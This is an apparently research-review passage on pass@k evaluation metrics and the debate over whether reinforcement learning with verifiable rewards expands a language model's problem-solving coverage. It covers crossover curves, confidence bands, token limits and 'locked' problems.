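The threshold τ has to be above the success rate of guessing. On four-option questions, a model that guesses every time has p = 0.25 and would get a Cover@0.2 of 100%. Cover@τ also needs many attempts per task. With eight attempts and τ = 0.8, a task counts if at least seven succeed. A task with p = 0.7 wrongly qualifies 26% of the time, and one with p = 0.85 wrongly fails to qualify 34% of the time. No fixed number of attempts gives an unbiased estimate, because a task's contribution to Cover@τ jumps from 0 to 1 when p reaches τ, while the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p, which can't jump.

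An earlier measure, G-Pass@k, avoids this last difficulty. It is the chance that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeed. An evaluator can estimate it without bias by counting groups of k attempts, as with pass@k and pass^k. For p = 0.7, the chance of at least six successes in eight attempts is 55%.

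## Does reinforcement learning add abilities? The dispute over crossing pass@k curves

RLVR usually raises a model's pass@1. It could do so by letting the model solve tasks that its base model could not, or by making it more reliable on tasks that the base model already solved occasionally. Pass@k at a large k looks like a way to tell these apart, because hundreds of attempts give the base model's rare successes a chance to appear. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test and found that base models overtake their trained versions when k is large. Researchers still disagree about how often this reversal is real and what it means.

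Failing a task in any finite number of attempts doesn't prove that a model could never solve it. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. They therefore ask what a base model can solve in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

### Base models catch up

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared each of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with a version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The six benchmarks ranged from school mathematics to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and generated answers at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens each. They attempted each task as many times as the largest k on the curve, typically between 128 and 1,024.

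The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

The trained models also solved very few tasks that their base models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, and all of those were among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't teach it new ones. In contrast, the distilled model they tested, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

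To check for lucky guesses, the researchers removed the AIME problems that the 7B base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. They then read every attempt that reached the correct answer on the remaining problems with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six such problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for four of six. On the hardest school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

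The reversal was less uniform when Yue and colleagues did the training themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
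| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model was practically level with the base model at k = 256, about seven problems behind on Omni-MATH and five ahead on MATH500. After 450 steps, it was 43 problems behind on Omni-MATH. The researchers also trained models with five other algorithms. At k = 256, three of these models matched or slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all five beat it on MATH500. The loss therefore depends on the training algorithm and the number of steps.

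Less varied output explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved the trained model's pass@k slightly, but it still fell behind the base model.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k gives a base model credit for a right answer even if the steps leading to it are wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such answers explain why base models appear to catch up. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. If d of n attempts succeed, the estimate is the usual unbiased formula with d in place of c.

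They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version, for k up to 1,024. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt that reached the correct answer. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The AIME 2025 result is the stronger evidence because the base model can't have memorised those problems, which appeared after its training data ended.

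The advantage was less apparent on MATH500 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its having been trained only on math problems with whole-number answers. Whatever the cause, flawed reasoning doesn't explain the kind of reversal that Yue and colleagues found on Minerva.

The judge is the weak point of this evidence. Its mistakes accumulate over many attempts, as a checker's do, and it may be more likely to approve a trained model's reasoning because that reasoning is orderly. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. They also applied a strict rule, accepting reasoning only if every judgement approved it, and the trained model still scored well. Yue and colleagues' own reading of solutions supports the opposite conclusion, but it covered a smaller model and only a handful of AIME problems.

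Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 above this, and the others average 0.16 below it. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so correct reasoning becomes more common.

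The argument fails on tasks where flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning. It also applies only to the training tasks, and only to groups with both successes and failures. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still came from flawed reasoning.

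### Longer and broader training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged training extends the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier researchers had trained on a single subject and for too few steps for real exploration to begin. Liu's group reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

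*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tests ProRL and other models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in six comparisons. The trained models could still solve roughly 93% to 99% of the questions their base models had solved. They also solved some new ones, but fewer than they lost, and this loss did not always show at small k. On Reasoning Gym, the result depended on the type of puzzle. ProRL gained coverage on some graph-colouring puzzles, but on questions about family relationships it scored higher than its base model with one attempt and lower with many.

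RLVR can sometimes add abilities, though. In Qu's experiments with digit strings, a model's pass@1 after RLVR was far above its pass@64 before RLVR. Those models had already learned the separate operations and learned to combine them through RLVR. Combining known operations may be easier than discovering an unfamiliar mathematical idea.

### Agents that search for information

Combining steps also matters for agents that use tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who directed the film, then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts won't help much, because it doesn't know the director's name when it writes the query.

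Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that each required two searches. They also fine-tuned a separate copy on worked examples for the same questions. They then made 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of the film-director kind, where the second search depends on the first:

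| Model, with up to five rounds | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Gained over the base model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77 | | |
| After GRPO | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 73 | 3 | 7 |

The curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. At k = 1, the base model led slightly, 36.3% to 33.5%. The GRPO model took the lead near k = 4 and was 4 points ahead at k = 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR gave the agent new capabilities.

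That conclusion rests on six questions whose outcome changed, five in one direction and one in the other. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO model missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning made the searches much less varied. The fine-tuned model produced about 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the GRPO model.

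Even the five gains don't prove that the base model lacked the ability. 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6%, as the confidence limits for all-failed tasks showed. Zhai and colleagues also found that GRPO mostly shifted the agent towards search strategies it already used. Both models stopped benefiting after two rounds of search, so the training didn't teach longer chains of searches.

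### How to tell whether two curves cross

Both sides of this dispute identify crossings by looking at plotted curves. Yang asks when the data support such a crossing. D(k) is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same tasks. A crossing requires D(k) to be positive at some small k and negative at some larger k.

Separate 95% intervals at each k can't establish this. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and the chance that at least one misses is higher. For 20 independent intervals, it would be 64%. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k are far from independent, because they reuse the same attempts. If chance makes the estimate of D(100) negative, the estimate of D(101) will almost certainly be negative too, so a long run of negative values may come from one unlucky set of attempts.

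Yang instead builds a band that contains the whole true curve in about 95% of evaluations:

1. For each task, compute the difference between the two models' pass@k estimates at every k. The average over tasks is the estimated curve.
2. Draw one random number per task from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiply that task's deviations from the average curve by this number at every k, then average over tasks. The result simulates the random error in the whole curve.
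3. Divide the simulated error at each k by the standard error there, and record the largest value, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times and find the value c that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.

The band is the estimated curve plus or minus c standard errors at each k. Using the same random number for a task at every k preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. A simpler correction would treat each k as a separate test with a stricter threshold, but in one of Yang's simulations it detected a real loss only half as often.

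The data support a crossover if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, the band was above zero from k = 1 to 10 and below zero from k = 61 to 128. The base model's pass@k therefore first exceeded DeepScaleR's somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61.

### Token limits can create or hide a crossing

An answer that reaches the token limit before it is finished usually counts as a failure, even if the reasoning was on track. Base models often write longer answers than their trained versions, so a low limit hurts them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 tasks with three limits:

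| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

More than half of the trained model's 19-point lead at the lowest limit disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish. The later reversal also did not appear at the low limit. In programming, a low limit favored the base model instead. With 2,000 tokens, two trained models ran out of tokens more often than their base model and scored below it at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, both led at k = 1, and there was no clear evidence that either fell behind at larger k.

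### Which crossovers hold up

Yang applied the band to nine public RLVR models at token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Half of the 1,000 tasks came from MATH500 and half from DeepScaleR's training problems. Four of the models were the SimpleRL-Zoo versions that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves visibly crossed those of their base models between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7B model's crossover met Yang's criterion, and the top of its band was less than 0.1 point below zero. After a correction for testing several models, none of the nine met the criterion.

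This weakens the evidence for those crossings but doesn't show that they were due to chance. The 32B model was 2.1 points behind at k = 128, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and Yang calculates that 1,000 tasks are often too few to detect losses of this size. The task set also didn't include Minerva, the source of the 9-point gap. Token limits can't explain much here either, since they cut off fewer than 2% of the answers from the Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

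For a cleaner test, Yang made 128 attempts at each of the 1,060 competition problems described earlier, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover | Base model first ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes | Between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes | Between k = 12 and 63 |
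| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No | Not within 128 attempts |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No | Unclear |

The 1.5B base model still had 7.8% of its answers cut off, compared with less than 1% for its trained versions. The data still supported DeepScaleR's crossover even when Yang counted up to 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off answers as correct.

ProRL, which bears directly on the claim about longer training, has the largest lead at k = 1, but its base model overtakes it on competition mathematics as k increases. ProRL may have gained coverage on other tasks, as some of the Reasoning Gym results suggest. Results for the two 7B models show that the base model does not always overtake the trained one within 128 attempts, but two models of each size are too few to tell whether size is the reason.

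### Tasks that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang found that RLVR can have opposite effects on equally hard tasks, whereas if it only sharpened a model's habits, it might simply make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The same pattern appeared in each half of the 128 attempts, so the difference wasn't noise.

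A small example shows how this produces a crossover. Suppose a base model solves each of two tasks with probability 0.02. Training raises one to 0.2 and lowers the other to zero:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| pass@8 | 14.9% | 41.6% |
| pass@34 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| pass@128 | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The average success probability rises fivefold, and the trained model leads up to k = 34. From k = 35 the base model leads because it can still solve both tasks.

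On the 1,060 competition problems, the average success rate on hard tasks also rose, but the results were similarly split. The base model had solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. After training, DeepScaleR failed every attempt at 16 of them and ProRL at 12. On the problems they still solved, the typical success rate was seven times the base model's.

Over all 1,060 problems, each trained model failed every attempt at 33 problems (3.1%) that the base model had solved. DeepScaleR solved 12 that the base model had missed, and ProRL solved 11. The net losses of 21 and 22 problems account exactly for the 2-point drops at k = 128. Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. A task that both models solve with probability 0.01 per attempt has a 20% chance of being solved only by the base model and the same chance of being solved only by the trained model.

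Yang calls the lost problems "locked" and reports that removing them eliminates every crossover. This must be true at k = 128, because removing every problem that only the base model solved leaves only ties and gains for the trained model. The trained models' answers to the locked problems are better evidence. More than 99% of them were complete, and the checker missed no correct answers. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the attempts, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that were not locked. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

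On one problem, the trained model gave the same wrong answer, 89/125, in 125 of 128 attempts. The correct answer was 179/250. The model's reasoning mentioned the overlap between regions that the correct solution has to account for, but then dismissed it and returned to the simpler calculation.

Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct base-model solution to each of nine locked problems. With up to 128 tokens of correct reasoning, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 2,048 tokens it succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, and with 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, in 17.2%. In an earlier set of 22 locked problems, further sampling produced at least one success on nine, but the other 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

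Yang attributes the outcome to how the base model's errors are distributed. If most of its wrong attempts give the same plausible answer, concentrating its output can make that answer more likely until it displaces the correct one. If the errors are spread over many answers, a rare correct answer has less competition. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related account, in which training uses only a limited number of attempts and can commit the model to the wrong one of two competing ways of answering. If each attempt has probability p = 0.02 of being correct, for example, a group of eight contains no correct answer 85% of the time.

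### Controlled runs up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their training data, training length and algorithm, so Yang also trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO on 8,000 problems. Three of these used groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts, and the fourth had a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The fifth version used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the 1,405 of those problems that had reference solutions.

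The test set had 3,000 new problems. Yang sampled 256 attempts at each problem from each model, then 4,096 fresh attempts at the 700 hardest. Every model had solved each of the other 2,300 problems at least nine times in 256 attempts, so all the models would almost certainly score 100% on those problems at a larger k.

| Training | First k behind the base model | Lead at k = 4,096 | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
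|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 points | −0.97 to 0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to 0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to 0.14 |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to 0.17 |
| SFT | Never | 0.80 | 0.23 to 1.37 |

All four GRPO versions fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind, by 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096. Only the crossover for groups of eight met Yang's criterion. The losses are small compared with that version's gain of about 23 points at k = 1. The SFT version gained about 12 points at k = 1 and was still 24 problems ahead at k = 4,096.

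The answers changed in line with the proposed mechanism. In an earlier test with 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, compared with 8.6 after SFT and 4.0 to 4.4 after GRPO. The most common answer's share rose from 51% to 69% with SFT and to at least 83% with GRPO. Larger groups miss rare successes less often, but groups of 16 did no better than groups of 4, so missed successes are probably not the whole explanation.

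The comparison doesn't show that SFT is always better for coverage. Much as in distillation, SFT's reference solutions gave the model information that GRPO had to find by trial and error. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, SFT reduced coverage. The GRPO runs were also short; DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps. All the models in this dispute are open and have at most 32 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the much larger training runs behind the leading models.

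### What pass@8 would have shown

In every crossover that met Yang's criterion, the trained model was still clearly ahead at k = 8. The base model could have taken the lead no earlier than k = 9 for DeepScaleR on the mixed set of 1,000 tasks, k = 11 on the 1,060 competition problems, and k = 95 in the controlled GRPO run. An evaluator who stopped at pass@8 would have seen the trained model's lead shrink but missed the reversal.

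A trained model's shrinking lead as k grows is weak evidence that the base model will eventually overtake it. Suppose training raises the success probability on every task from 0.3 to 0.5. The trained model leads by 20 points at k = 1 and by only about 5 at k = 8, because both scores are approaching 100%, but the curves never cross.

In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks, the lead from reinforcement learning shrank as k grew but did not clearly reverse. Training raised the pass@1 of Qwen-3.8-27b by about 9 points overall, with gains ranging from 4 points on retail tasks to 14.5 on banking support. The difference was no longer significant at k = 5, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost level.

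Milletarì and Kundu read this as a gain in reliability on tasks the base model could already solve, with little added coverage. The results for individual tasks fit that reading, though they changed more than the averages did. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90, including 35 that neither version solved. Many of the small changes are probably noise. With only 20 attempts per task, the data can't show whether the base model would move ahead at k = 50 or k = 100, where the crossovers in competition mathematics became clear.

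Testing whether training has narrowed the range of tasks a model can solve therefore requires measuring well beyond k = 8. Yang's results suggest at least 128 attempts per task for models like DeepScaleR and several hundred for lightly trained ones. They also suggest using a thousand or more tasks and a token limit that lets both the original and trained models finish. Pass@1 and pass@8 are enough to show whether training has made the model more useful to someone who will make only a few attempts.
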